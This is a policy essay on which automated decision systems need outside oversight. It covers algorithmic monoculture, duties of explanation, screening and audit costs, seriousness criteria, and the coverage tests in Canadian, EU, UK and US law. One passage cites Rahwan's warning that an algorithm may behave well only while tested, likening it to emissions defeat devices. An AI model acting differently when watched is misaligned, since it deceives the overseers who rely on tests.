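Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the main reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. In their example, two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate comes last in two of them, so her chance of being left out is a third if every ranking is equally likely. With two separate algorithms,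 there are 36 pairs of rankings, and she is left out in 12, which is also a third. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by the first firm may be hired by the second, because the first firm's choice has left the pool.

This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it works less well for decisions without a fixed number of places. If 20 housing charities each help anyone who scores above a threshold, and all use the same faulty score, a person it wrongly scores below the threshold is refused by all 20, and nobody else is helped in her place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed threshold changes the result, but object that assuming one in hiring amounts to assuming more jobs.

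They also point out that monoculture can make discrimination easier to find, since the outcomes depend on one ranking. This supports selective oversight, because a body that examined one vendor closely could learn about the systems of 156 employers without 156 full reviews. But it would first have to know which employers used that vendor, including those whose own use looked too small to matter. The research on monoculture therefore provides a much clearer case for collecting basic information about every system than for reviewing every system in depth.

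### Does a government owe reasons whatever the stakes?

Binns starts from public reason, the idea in political philosophy that the rules people impose on each other need justifications all reasonable people could accept. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. The bank says its model has predicted well in the past, and the customer replies that mere correlation is not a fair reason to refuse her. If the bank could always settle such disputes by its own standards, its explanation would be a formality, but if customers could always apply theirs, anybody could veto a sound system. Binns would therefore make the bank defend the model on grounds that both sides should accept.

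This applies to loans of any size, but it does depend on the context. Binns notes that dating services sort people by gender without outcry, and that it may be right to hold elected governments to stricter standards than companies.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher discusses public decisions that people have to obey, using "algocracy" to mean governance organised around algorithms. He argues that people must be able to participate in and understand decision-making for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. On his view, taxpayers must be able to scrutinise the factors a program uses to pick out likely evaders, though not every line of its code. He also warns that agencies may start with systems that are easy to follow and end up with ones that nobody can follow, which is a reason to keep watching systems that begin as minor.

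However, Danaher accepts that algorithms can improve outcomes and may be fairer than officials, and that these gains have to be weighed against the loss of understanding. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* challenges Danaher's argument, holding that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. A program that was hard to understand but wronged nobody would then not threaten legitimacy, and the duty to explain every system would need another basis.

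Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern through software owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, because the community authorises their power and must be able to tell whether they use it properly. In one of his examples, a town picks 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of the choice. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, he can't show that he has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

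Although the litter example concerns a small matter, Lazar limits his main requirement to high-stakes power used to govern, and says that the standards can be "very permissive" when little is at stake. He counts decisions as high-stakes if they are modest for each person but important in total, such as which posts a social media platform promotes. Officials don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to give an explanation when asked, and explaining the system as a whole is often enough.

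These arguments make a good case that a public agency should be able to explain any system it uses to govern people, with more detail as the stakes rise. They don't establish that a government owes a full account of everything it automates. An agency's ability to explain a system is useful only if somebody is entitled to ask for the explanation. The case is weaker for private companies, whose customers have not authorised them to govern and can sometimes go elsewhere.

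### The argument for selective reach

Some people argue that an oversight body should cover only the systems likely to do serious harm. They also have plausible reasons: oversight bodies have few staff, most automated systems are trivial, and a duty that applies to every system produces forms that nobody reads.

The public, like officials, has limited attention. Rahwan discusses the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought that lay people could not be informed about every policy question and that even an expert in medicine could not judge monetary policy. Rahwan largely agrees, but replies that experts alone can't dictate what society should value. An oversight body faces a similar problem to the one Lippmann described, since someone who understands tax software may know little about hospital triage.

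Most automated decision systems are probably trivial, if one counts every mail filter and room-booking tool. But people who call a system trivial are usually looking at one output at a time. Someone judging that way could also have called the pymetrics models trivial, since each only screened people for one kind of job.

The claim about box-ticking has less support. Binns does warn that accountability can become a "ritualised compliance procedure", but he blames this on letting the decision-maker's own standards prevail, which could happen even under a law that covered only ten systems. The claim is still plausible, because staff who learn that nobody reads their forms will stop taking care over them, and an official who has approved 200 harmless ones may approve the next without thinking. This is a stronger reason to keep the form short for minor systems and make sure somebody reads it than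 to exempt those systems altogether.

### What screening saves and what it misses

An example with invented figures shows how much a shortage of staff matters. A government uses 1,000 automated decision systems. A full review of one takes 200 hours, a quick screening takes 4, and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. Sixty of the systems need a full review, but nobody knows which. Screening flags 54 of them and misses 6. For simplicity, the example assumes that screening flags no harmless systems and that a full review always finds the fault.

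| Plan | Hours | Reviewers needed | Systems found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully review all 1,000 | 200,000 | 125 | 60 |
| Screen all 1,000, fully review the 54 flagged | 14,800 | About 9 | 54 |
| The same, plus a random audit of 5% of the other 946 | About 24,200 | About 15 | 54.3 on average |

Governments are unlikely to pay to review everything, because that would take almost 14 times as many people as screening first, and 94% of their work would go into systems that didn't need review.

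The screening itself takes 4,000 hours, the work of two and a half reviewers. Letting operators screen their own systems would save the government only that much work, which seems too little to justify relying on operators who have a motive to understate how serious their systems' decisions are. False alarms create much more work. If a more cautious screener also flagged 100 harmless systems, the body would need another twelve or thirteen reviewers, so it is important to know which features mark a serious decision.

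The random audit covers about 47 of the 946 and needs about six extra reviewers, yet it finds on average only 0.3 of the six missed systems a year. In roughly three years out of four it would find none. If the body drew a fresh sample each year, a missed system would wait 20 years on average to be audited. A clean result is also weak evidence that screening missed few systems, because even if it had missed 20 instead of 6, the audit would find none in more than one year out of three. The audit may still deter operators from lying on their forms, because any of them could be audited.

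The body therefore needs other ways to learn about the systems it has missed. The screener passed them because they looked harmless from the outside, but the people affected may know that they cause harm. If half of the six led to a credible complaint within a year, the body would learn of three, ten times as many as the audit finds, and could review them in 600 hours, plus the time spent sifting complaints that led nowhere. Operators and their staff can also report incidents. A clerk may notice that a program has sent 500 people the wrong letter before any of them realises it was wrong.

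These routes have gaps. Claimants and job applicants rarely see anyone else's result, so they are unlikely to notice a fault that shows up only across many results. People who are ill or in debt may not complain at all. Random audits therefore remain useful even though they find little, and an oversight body could improve its chances of finding such faults by sampling more heavily where many organisations use the same model.

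None of this helps if the law puts the 946 systems outside the body's remit once they pass the screening. A complaint could then reveal a serious fault that the body has no power to investigate.

### Reach and depth

Much of the dispute comes from treating the reach and depth of review as one thing. The need to sort systems, the danger of shared models and the duty to answer when asked are reasons for wide reach, while the shortage of staff and the risk of box-ticking are reasons to limit depth. A government can accept both sets of reasons. Under the nine-reviewer plan in the example, someone looks at all 1,000 systems, but only 54 get a full review.

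The depth of oversight can also change over time. A system that gets a brief entry in a register this year might need a full review next year if people complain, 50 more agencies buy it, or its operator puts it to a new use. Rahwan warns that an algorithm might behave well only while someone is testing it. Some cars passed formal tests but had "defeat devices" that interfered with their emissions controls on the road. He therefore wants auditors to monitor systems in real use as well as before approval.

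Separating reach from depth still leaves open what counts as a system. If the government in the example counted every spreadsheet formula and email rule, it might have 100,000 systems instead of 1,000. Screening them at four hours each would take 250 reviewers, twice as many as fully reviewing the original thousand would. The government could instead give the body power to examine anything but require entries only for programs that affect decisions about people or organisations. The body would then know less about how widely some small tools had spread, and critics could fairly object that it will rarely use its power to examine unlisted systems.

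People also disagree about whether oversight should cover private companies. The arguments about public power apply weakly to them, but the best evidence on shared models comes from private hiring. Someone concerned mainly with legitimate government would cover every public system and few private ones. Someone who worries about people being shut out everywhere would also want records from employers and lenders, and would have to justify the cost to a small firm that uses one purchased tool.

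People also disagree about whether shallow coverage is worth having. Green's worry about human review applies here too, because the public may take a register entry as a sign that somebody has checked the system. Supporters can reply that even a bare entry gives outsiders somewhere to start. Who is right depends partly on whether oversight bodies follow up on the systems they list.

Finally, a brief look at every system will not satisfy someone who thinks each person is entitled to an explanation of her own case. Lazar would often accept a general explanation of how the system works, but a claimant who has lost a week's money may want to know why it happened to her, even if the agency considers the sum small.

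## Which features make a decision need outside scrutiny?

An oversight body that can screen every system but fully review only a few needs to know which features make a decision serious. Seven features recur in proposals by scholars and international organisations. A conscientious operator would weigh most of them anyway, so each one also needs a reason why the operator's own care is not enough and outside review is needed.

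### Seven criteria

The most obvious feature is how much harm a wrong decision can do. A bad risk score is more serious than a bad film recommendation because it can keep a defendant in jail for months. The team that decides whether the software has been tested enough doesn't suffer that harm if it is wrong, and it may have a launch date to meet. An outsider with no stake in the launch can judge the evidence more impartially.

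Harm also matters more when nobody can undo it. Under the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding guide to assessing how AI systems affect human rights, assessors consider how far people could return to their earlier position. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing language models for bias, gives the examples of a misdiagnosis that delays life-saving treatment and a wrongful judgment that makes someone lose custody of a child. Courts and complaint bodies mostly act after the harm is done, which is too late in such cases. Somebody therefore has to check the system before it is used, and the operator shouldn't be the only one to do so, because it has an interest in going ahead.

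When a system affects many people, small losses can add up to a large total even though no one loses enough to take legal action. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls this the threshold problem. If software overcharges a million customers by $3 each, none of them will hire a lawyer, and a company that keeps the money may not look hard for the fault. A regulator can bring one case on behalf of all the customers.

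A decision needs more outside scrutiny when the people it affects can't go elsewhere. Krafft, Zweig and König argue in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* that operators have a reason to serve people who can easily switch. A shop can lose customers who dislike its recommendations, but a benefits agency loses no business by treating a claimant badly, because she can't apply to another government. Any pressure on the agency therefore has to come from an institution.

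People can leave or complain only if they notice the error. Smuha writes that because these systems are opaque, people often don't know that one has harmed them, and those who suspect it struggle to prove it. The operator may not notice either. A firm whose software rejects a good applicant never sees her work, so even careful managers get no sign of the mistake. Someone has to look for such mistakes in the records of many cases.

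Some decisions involve a choice that care alone cannot settle, because people disagree about what the right answer is. Since predictions are sometimes wrong, someone has to decide how much risk to accept, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats as an ethical decision. Engineers' expertise does not give them the authority to make that choice for everyone else, as in Rahwan's example of self-driving cars.

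Finally, the same error hurts some people more than others, and those it hurts most are often the least able to contest it. *HALF* mentions mental health patients, job seekers facing discrimination and people dealing with the legal system. The Council of Europe has assessors consider vulnerability within the other criteria by asking who would suffer most, which groups have the largest share of members exposed, and who would find it hardest to recover. A body that waits for complaints will hear little from these people, so their vulnerability is a reason to have an oversight body that can start its own investigations.

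*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of general rules because credit rating and predictive policing carry different risks and nobody can assess fairness in the abstract. It recommends asking, sector by sector, whether algorithms undermine the purpose of the existing law. This approach is persuasive for defining faults, since the presumption of innocence matters in a criminal court but has no real equivalent in a loan application. But a body that covers several sectors still needs criteria that work across all of them to decide where to send its auditors.

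### Krafft, Zweig and König's five classes

Krafft and colleagues turn most of these criteria into a scheme with two axes and five classes. They start from economics, where a principal is someone who relies on an agent to act for her, as a client relies on a lawyer. The agent may know more than the principal does and want something different.

In one principal-agent account of automated decisions, the principal is the person the system affects, even if she hired no one, and the agent is the system together with the people who commissioned and built it. For example, a job applicant never asked for screening software, but she can legitimately expect it not to mark her down for being a woman. Agency loss is the gap between what the system does and what the principal can legitimately expect of it.

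One axis is the harm that agency loss could do. This excludes unavoidable mistakes, since human decision-makers make those too. It grows with the seriousness of the decision and the number of people, and it includes collective effects that don't show up in any one person's case. The other axis is how much room there is for agency loss. Four things increase it:

- People can't easily switch to another system, or can't opt out at all because the state runs it.
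- They can't judge from the outputs whether the system is serving them well.
- The system is complex enough to learn rules that nobody foresaw.
- It runs without a human re-examining its decisions.

Krafft and colleagues prefer "scope" to probability here because often nobody knows the probability. As harm and scope rise, so do the duties:

| Class | Situation | Duties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
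| 0 | Negligible harm; agency loss very unlikely | Little or nothing beyond ordinary competition | A service that picks clothes for customers, who can return them |
| 1 | Negligible harm per decision, but a total that matters; some scope for agency loss | Disclose how the system works in general; let outsiders test it by comparing inputs with outputs | Advertisements on a search engine |
| 2 | Significant harm to individuals or a group; notable scope | Show that the system pursues acceptable objectives, for instance by testing it against a fairness requirement | Recruitment software |
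| 3 | Severe harm; notable scope | Full audit of the data, learning method and quality measures; decisions that auditors can trace; possibly only models that people can interpret | Detecting breast cancer in scans |
| 4 | Intolerable harm or value trade-offs, even with safeguards | Do not use the system | Lethal autonomous weapons, a disputed case |

A music service's song suggestions would belong in Class 0, since a listener knows at once whether she likes a song and can skip it or cancel her subscription. If the service quietly promoted its own recordings, the suggestions would fit better in Class 1, because no listener could detect that from her own playlist.

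The pymetrics models that screened applicants for 156 employers go in Class 2 with other recruitment software. An auditor can test how a model treats women in general, which a rejected applicant has no way to tell.

The monthly calculation of Universal Credit is harder to classify. Claimants have no alternative, and their statements explain little. A family that loses most of a payment may fall behind on rent, which suggests Class 3. But the software applies fixed rules and can't learn anything unexpected, and Krafft and colleagues designed the scheme mainly for systems that learn. Class 3 still seems right, because the payday fault that four single parents challenged in court might well have passed a Class 2 test of whether the software did what the department intended.

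Krafft and colleagues don't claim that the boundaries are sharp. Two officials could easily disagree over whether a harm is significant or severe, and the two categories carry very different duties. Their case for institutions is clearer. Individuals lack the time and expertise to hold these systems to account, and operators sometimes have good reasons not to publish the details, such as trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system. A regulator can examine those details on the public's behalf.

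They also accept that even a Class 3 audit does not settle value judgments, such as how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release a dangerous one.

### Which choices need democratic approval?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, takes up this problem by sorting the decisions of American government agencies into three types.

Type 1 decisions, such as whether an applicant's condition meets the legal definition of disability, apply fairly settled criteria to large numbers of cases. A court can check whether the agency used the right standard and treated the applicant fairly, but it can't do this for millions of claims. Caputo therefore suggests using samples and appeals to estimate rates of error and bias. Software has an advantage here because correcting an algorithm applies to every case it decides afterwards, while correcting one official's decision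 does little for her colleagues' cases.

Type 2 decisions set technical rules, such as limits on air pollution. The agency has to combine epidemiology, economics and policy. Judges can check that it gave reasons, but not that its science is sound. Opponents exploit this by flooding the agency with studies and objections that might later support a lawsuit. A recent revision of the American standard for fine particles changed one number, took three years and drew 700,000 comments.

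Type 3 decisions are trade-offs between values, such as drug safety and patients' access to drugs, or privacy and security in surveillance. Reasonable people disagree about these even when they agree on the science. Reviewing the agency's procedure helps least here, because a complete file doesn't give the agency authority to make the choice. Caputo argues that such decisions need democratic legitimation, which no technical system can supply, however capable. He warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system settles the question and its apparent neutrality hides that there was a choice. He would let AI set out the options and show who gains and loses under each, but leave the decision to democratic institutions.

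This argument applies even to a system that predicts consequences perfectly, because its predictions could show legislators how much harm each option would do, but not how much to accept. Unelected officials already make many Type 3 decisions, often because Congress can't or won't, and a critic could argue that this makes handing some to software a smaller step than it sounds. Caputo acknowledges the practice but considers it a legitimacy problem too, and automating it wouldn't make it more democratic.

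The types are harder to separate in a working system than on paper. Suppose software uses a formula to set budgets for disabled people's home care. Applying the formula to one person is a Type 1 decision. Deciding how much help to give someone who can't wash alone, compared with someone who can't cook, is a Type 3 decision, which a few officials and a contractor may have made years earlier. An oversight body therefore has to classify the choices within a system as well as the system itself.

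Caputo's types also don't measure how serious a decision is. A disability decision may involve little discretion and still determine whether someone can pay the rent. Krafft's classes help determine how closely to examine a system, while Caputo's types are more useful for deciding who should examine it. Auditors with good samples can handle much of Type 1, but they have no special authority on Type 3.

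Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, would restrict automation further, keeping a human present in any government decision that involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their examples include a decision on a single welfare case, whereas Caputo thinks AI could considerably improve benefits decisions. Engin and colleagues concede that software may be more consistent and easier to inspect than a bureaucracy, but reply that this improves the output without making anyone accountable for it.

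Engin and colleagues are right that somebody has to answer for the decision, but it is less clear that this person must take part in every case. Case-by-case reviewers often perform poorly, and a minister could answer for the whole system. Engin and colleagues argue that people who write rules in advance did not decide the cases they never foresaw. That is a good reason to send unusual claims to a person, but a weaker reason to send routine ones.

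### A rough measure of uncorrected harm

Several of the criteria fit into a simple formula:

uncorrected harm = people × error rate × average loss × share of errors never corrected

Here are two invented systems. One pays energy rebates to two million households, and the other sets care budgets for 10,000 disabled people.

| | Rebates | Care budgets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000,000 | 10,000 |
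| Error rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 500 |
| Average loss per error | $20 | $8,000 |
| Share never corrected | 10% | 80% |
| Uncorrected harm | $20,000 | $3,200,000 |

The rebate system covers 200 times as many people as the care system and makes 20 times as many mistakes, but the care system causes 160 times as much uncorrected harm. Someone who ranked systems by the number of people affected would inspect the wrong one first. Even if nobody ever corrected a rebate error, the harm would total only $200,000.

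An oversight body can change the share of errors that go uncorrected without changing the software. If a better appeal route cut that share from 80% to 10% for care errors, the harm would fall from $3.2 million to $400,000. Halving the error rate would reduce it only to $1.6 million.

The figures are only as accurate as the count of errors. If the care agency recorded an error only when it corrected one, it would count 100 errors instead of 500 and report no uncorrected harm, because it had corrected every error it counted. Counting this way would also show no uncorrected harm for a system whose victims never complained.

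Totals also don't show how losses are distributed. If 160,000 households each lost $20, the harm would again be $3.2 million, but few people would think that as bad as 400 disabled people each losing $8,000 of care. Those 400 people's losses would be worse still if most of them belonged to one ethnic group, or if other agencies' systems were also failing them.

Some wrongs can't sensibly be measured in money. If police hold a woman overnight because of a false facial recognition match, she may lose no wages, but they have still taken away her liberty. An agency that wrongly accuses a man of fraud by form letter and withdraws the accusation a week later may harm only his dignity. Smuha adds that some harms fall on society as a whole. Even people whom a biased facial recognition system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally, and adding up the losses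 of those it does scan would leave out that interest.

The formula also works only if everyone agrees on what counts as an error. If the care agency deliberately gives smaller budgets to people who live with relatives, those budgets don't count as errors, so the calculated harm is zero even if the policy is unfair.

A high result is therefore a good reason to review a system sooner, but a low one may only mean that nobody has examined the system, so it is a poor reason to delay review.

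### When the criteria conflict

A decision can be trivial for each person and still affect millions. Under the Council of Europe's guide, assessors may consider slight effects on many people as well as grave effects on a few, but they must decide for themselves how to combine the two. Engin and colleagues discuss the software that ranks and removes posts on social media. Few of its decisions matter much individually, but the pattern across millions can narrow what the public gets to read. Putting a person in charge of each post would achieve little, so they call for an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and has the power to correct it.

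The same approach would suit the rebates. A monitor could compare error rates across regions and types of household every month for as long as the rebates continue, and nobody would need to audit each $20 payment.

In the opposite case, a grave decision with an easy appeal, outside scrutiny seems less necessary because people can get mistakes corrected themselves. American health insurance offers some evidence. Insurers often require approval before a treatment, known as prior authorisation, and patients or their doctors can appeal a refusal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans within Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older people. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of these plans' refusals in 2024, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded fully or partly. The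 figures cover decisions by staff as well as by software.

At these rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 115 appeals, of which about 93 succeed. If a fifth of the 885 unchallenged refusals were wrong, which is a guess, 177 mistakes would stand. About two-thirds of all wrong refusals would then go uncorrected, even though most appeals succeed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among unchallenged refusals should be well below 80.7%, but we can't tell from the appeal figures how far below. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) also notes that some appeals may succeed because the original request lacked a document, in which case the insurer made no mistake.

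Appeals against an insurer's refusal seem to succeed more often when an independent reviewer may check the result. According to KFF, the largest insurers in 2025 reversed 67% of appealed refusals in their Medicare plans, compared with 47% in plans under Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans that people buy on the federal insurance marketplace. Of the three, only the Medicare plans automatically send a case to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal. Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of this review makes Medicare insurers look more closely at the first appeal. The markets differ in other ways, so this may not fully explain the gap.

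An easy appeal justifies less scrutiny only if the people harmed use it in time. A reversal does little for a patient whose condition worsened while she waited. The 2025 reporting rules help little, because they require insurers to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not how many they received. A regulator could learn more by having independent doctors review a few hundred refusals that nobody appealed.

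## How do laws decide which systems are covered?

An oversight body can weigh the seriousness of a decision case by case, but an agency that is about to buy software needs to know in advance what the law requires of it. Legislators therefore write threshold tests. The tests in Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States differ mainly on three choices:

- whether to cover only AI, or rules-based systems as well
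- whether to cover only decisions that software makes alone, or also decisions that a human signs
- who decides whether a system meets the test

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new systems in most federal departments since April 2020. It doesn't bind private companies. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives five conditions, all of which a system must meet:

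1. A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count, but the Canada Revenue Agency does not, because of its own founding statute.
2. The department built or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly changed it since.
3. It plays some part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's or business's legal rights, privileges or interests.
4. It replaces or assists human judgement.
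5. It affects real clients, if only in a pilot.

The directive applies even when a person signs off on the decision. It covers software that only summarises a file for the officer who decides, and tools that filter résumés for government jobs. It also covers rules-based systems, as a 2026 Australian bill would.

The fourth condition leaves a gap, however. The directive does not cover software that automates a calculation or applies a clear rule from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18, because such software does not replace human judgement. It arguably would not cover Universal Credit's monthly calculation either, since the software applied regulations that tied each award to fixed dates. It would probably cover Robodebt, because the averaging rule replaced an officer's assessment of what people had earned.

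If a system meets all five conditions, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact on people and the environment, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The impact questions, as worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), include whether people can reverse the effects of a decision, how long the effects last and how much they could harm someone's health or income.

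The department's score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, and Level III from 51% to 75%. Level IV covers anything above 75%.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department is doing to reduce the risks, for example by consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail. If it earns at least 80% of these mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. Because the rule is all or nothing, one point can matter a great deal, as in this invented case:

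| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Risk score before deduction | 90 | 90 |
| Deduction | 0 | 13.5 |
| Final score | 90 (53%) | 76.5 (45%) |
| Level | III | II |

The extra point moves the system from a level where a human must make the final decision to one where software may decide alone. The same could happen to any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99.

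The government last amended the directive in June 2025. The requirements below come from the draft it circulated beforehand, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | Same | Notice that also points to a published explanation | Same as III |
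| Explanation | General account of the system | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
| Peer review | None | One qualified expert | One qualified expert | Two qualified experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human role | Checks quality and can override | Same | Makes the final decision | Same as III |
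| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The scoring has some odd results. A system that scored the maximum for its impact and for the type of decision, and nothing anywhere else, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be in Level II. A real system with such grave effects would probably pick up points elsewhere, but the example shows how little harm to people counts by itself. Officials are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that has investigated less can get a lower score.

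The department fills in the questionnaire itself and must publish the result. The Secretariat oversees compliance. In the draft, peer reviewers also examine the questionnaire, but Level I systems have no peer reviewers. A department that wrongly scores its system at Level I therefore avoids the experts most likely to notice the error.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used with employment insurance claims gave it 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire. That low score put the tool in Level I, so the department did not have to get a peer review or notify claimants. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* still required no notice at that level.

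### Decisions that software makes alone

European data protection law starts from the opposite concern, that a decision might involve no human. A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed someone's behaviour, and the EU extended the idea to other decisions in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

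*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the regulation's three conditions: there must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects are an automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The system doesn't have to learn from data, so a fixed formula can qualify.

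An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Rijo notes that European data protection authorities read the article as a ban that applies even if nobody complains, and that they don't accept a token review as human involvement.

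The word "solely" is hard to apply when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a score to a bank that refused someone a loan. The bureau could argue that it had made no decision, and the bank that its own staff had made it. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection, since the bank may not know how the bureau reached its score.

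The SCHUFA ruling extends Article 22 to some decisions that a human signs, but it doesn't settle how strongly an organisation using a score must draw on it. A landlord who rejects everyone below 600 clearly draws strongly on the score. The answer is less clear for a landlord who also looks at payslips and references but has never accepted anyone below 600.

People also need to know how a decision was made before they can challenge it. Under a February 2025 ruling that Rijo describes, an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to an authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

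The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

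The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. They also let a minister specify, by regulation, cases that do or do not count as having such involvement. This power could give businesses more certainty, but it also lets a minister change which decisions the law covers without a new Act.

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 would also narrow the test by excluding systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type. The exclusion makes sense for payment cards, but if applied broadly it could leave out many rules-based systems, including some that decide who gets a home.

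Whether the rules cover a hiring system can depend on which decision a human takes part in. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes an AI tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and gives a manager a shortlist of ten, all of whom she invites to interview after a glance. Even if she studied those ten applications carefully, nobody would have read the 490 that the tool rejected. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, hiring is outside the rules when a recruiter weighs the score and answers of every candidate, including the low scorers, together with other information.

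Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions, perhaps without realising it. A sample of 30 employers can't show how common this mistake is, but it suggests that some organisations misclassify their systems unintentionally.

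### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mostly by their use. An annex lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. It names particular uses within these areas, such as filtering job applications, scoring people's credit and assessing whether they qualify for public benefits.

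Having a person sign off on a system's decisions doesn't remove it from the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems. The Act requires providers (usually the companies that develop the systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Some organisations that use these systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. The law firm DLA Piper notes that this assessment must describe the arrangements for human oversight, internal governance and complaints.

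The EU AI Act covers only AI, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems that run solely on rules written by people. So if officials wrote every rule in a piece of benefits software, it can cut off thousands of families without coming under the Act's high-risk requirements.

Article 6(3) creates a further exemption. A system on the list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the decision. It must also do one of four things:

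- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improve work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating documents

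The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons and show them to any authority that asks. It must also register the system in an EU database before selling it, so that authorities know about the exemption and can more easily check it. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

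In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the duty to register exempt systems and postponing the high-risk rules, as part of a package of changes called the digital omnibus. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to keep the duty but delay the rules. The rules for the uses listed in the annex, originally due on 2 August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, a company that uses software to reject applicants must still comply with Article 22.

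FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), from the EU's fundamental rights agency, stresses the risks of using AI to help decide who receives benefits or asylum, and cautions that some of the Act's provisions are open to interpretation. The phrase "materially influence" is an example. A program that summarises an asylum file may seem only preparatory, but it could change the result by leaving out one fact.

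### The American tests

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. Federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which creates a category of "high-impact AI". A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Like the EU's AI Act, the memorandum excludes systems whose behaviour people have fully specified in rules.

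The memorandum lists uses that count as high-impact unless the agency documents why they don't. For a high-impact use, an agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal, among other things. But the agency itself decides which uses are high-impact, and its own chief AI officer can waive requirements with written reasons.

According to National Law Review's *California Employers Face New Challenges for HR Data Processing* (2025), California's Civil Rights Council secured approval for its employment regulations in June 2025, and the board of the state's privacy agency approved separate regulations in July. The employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to software that makes hiring decisions or helps people make them, so they still apply when a person signs off on the decision.

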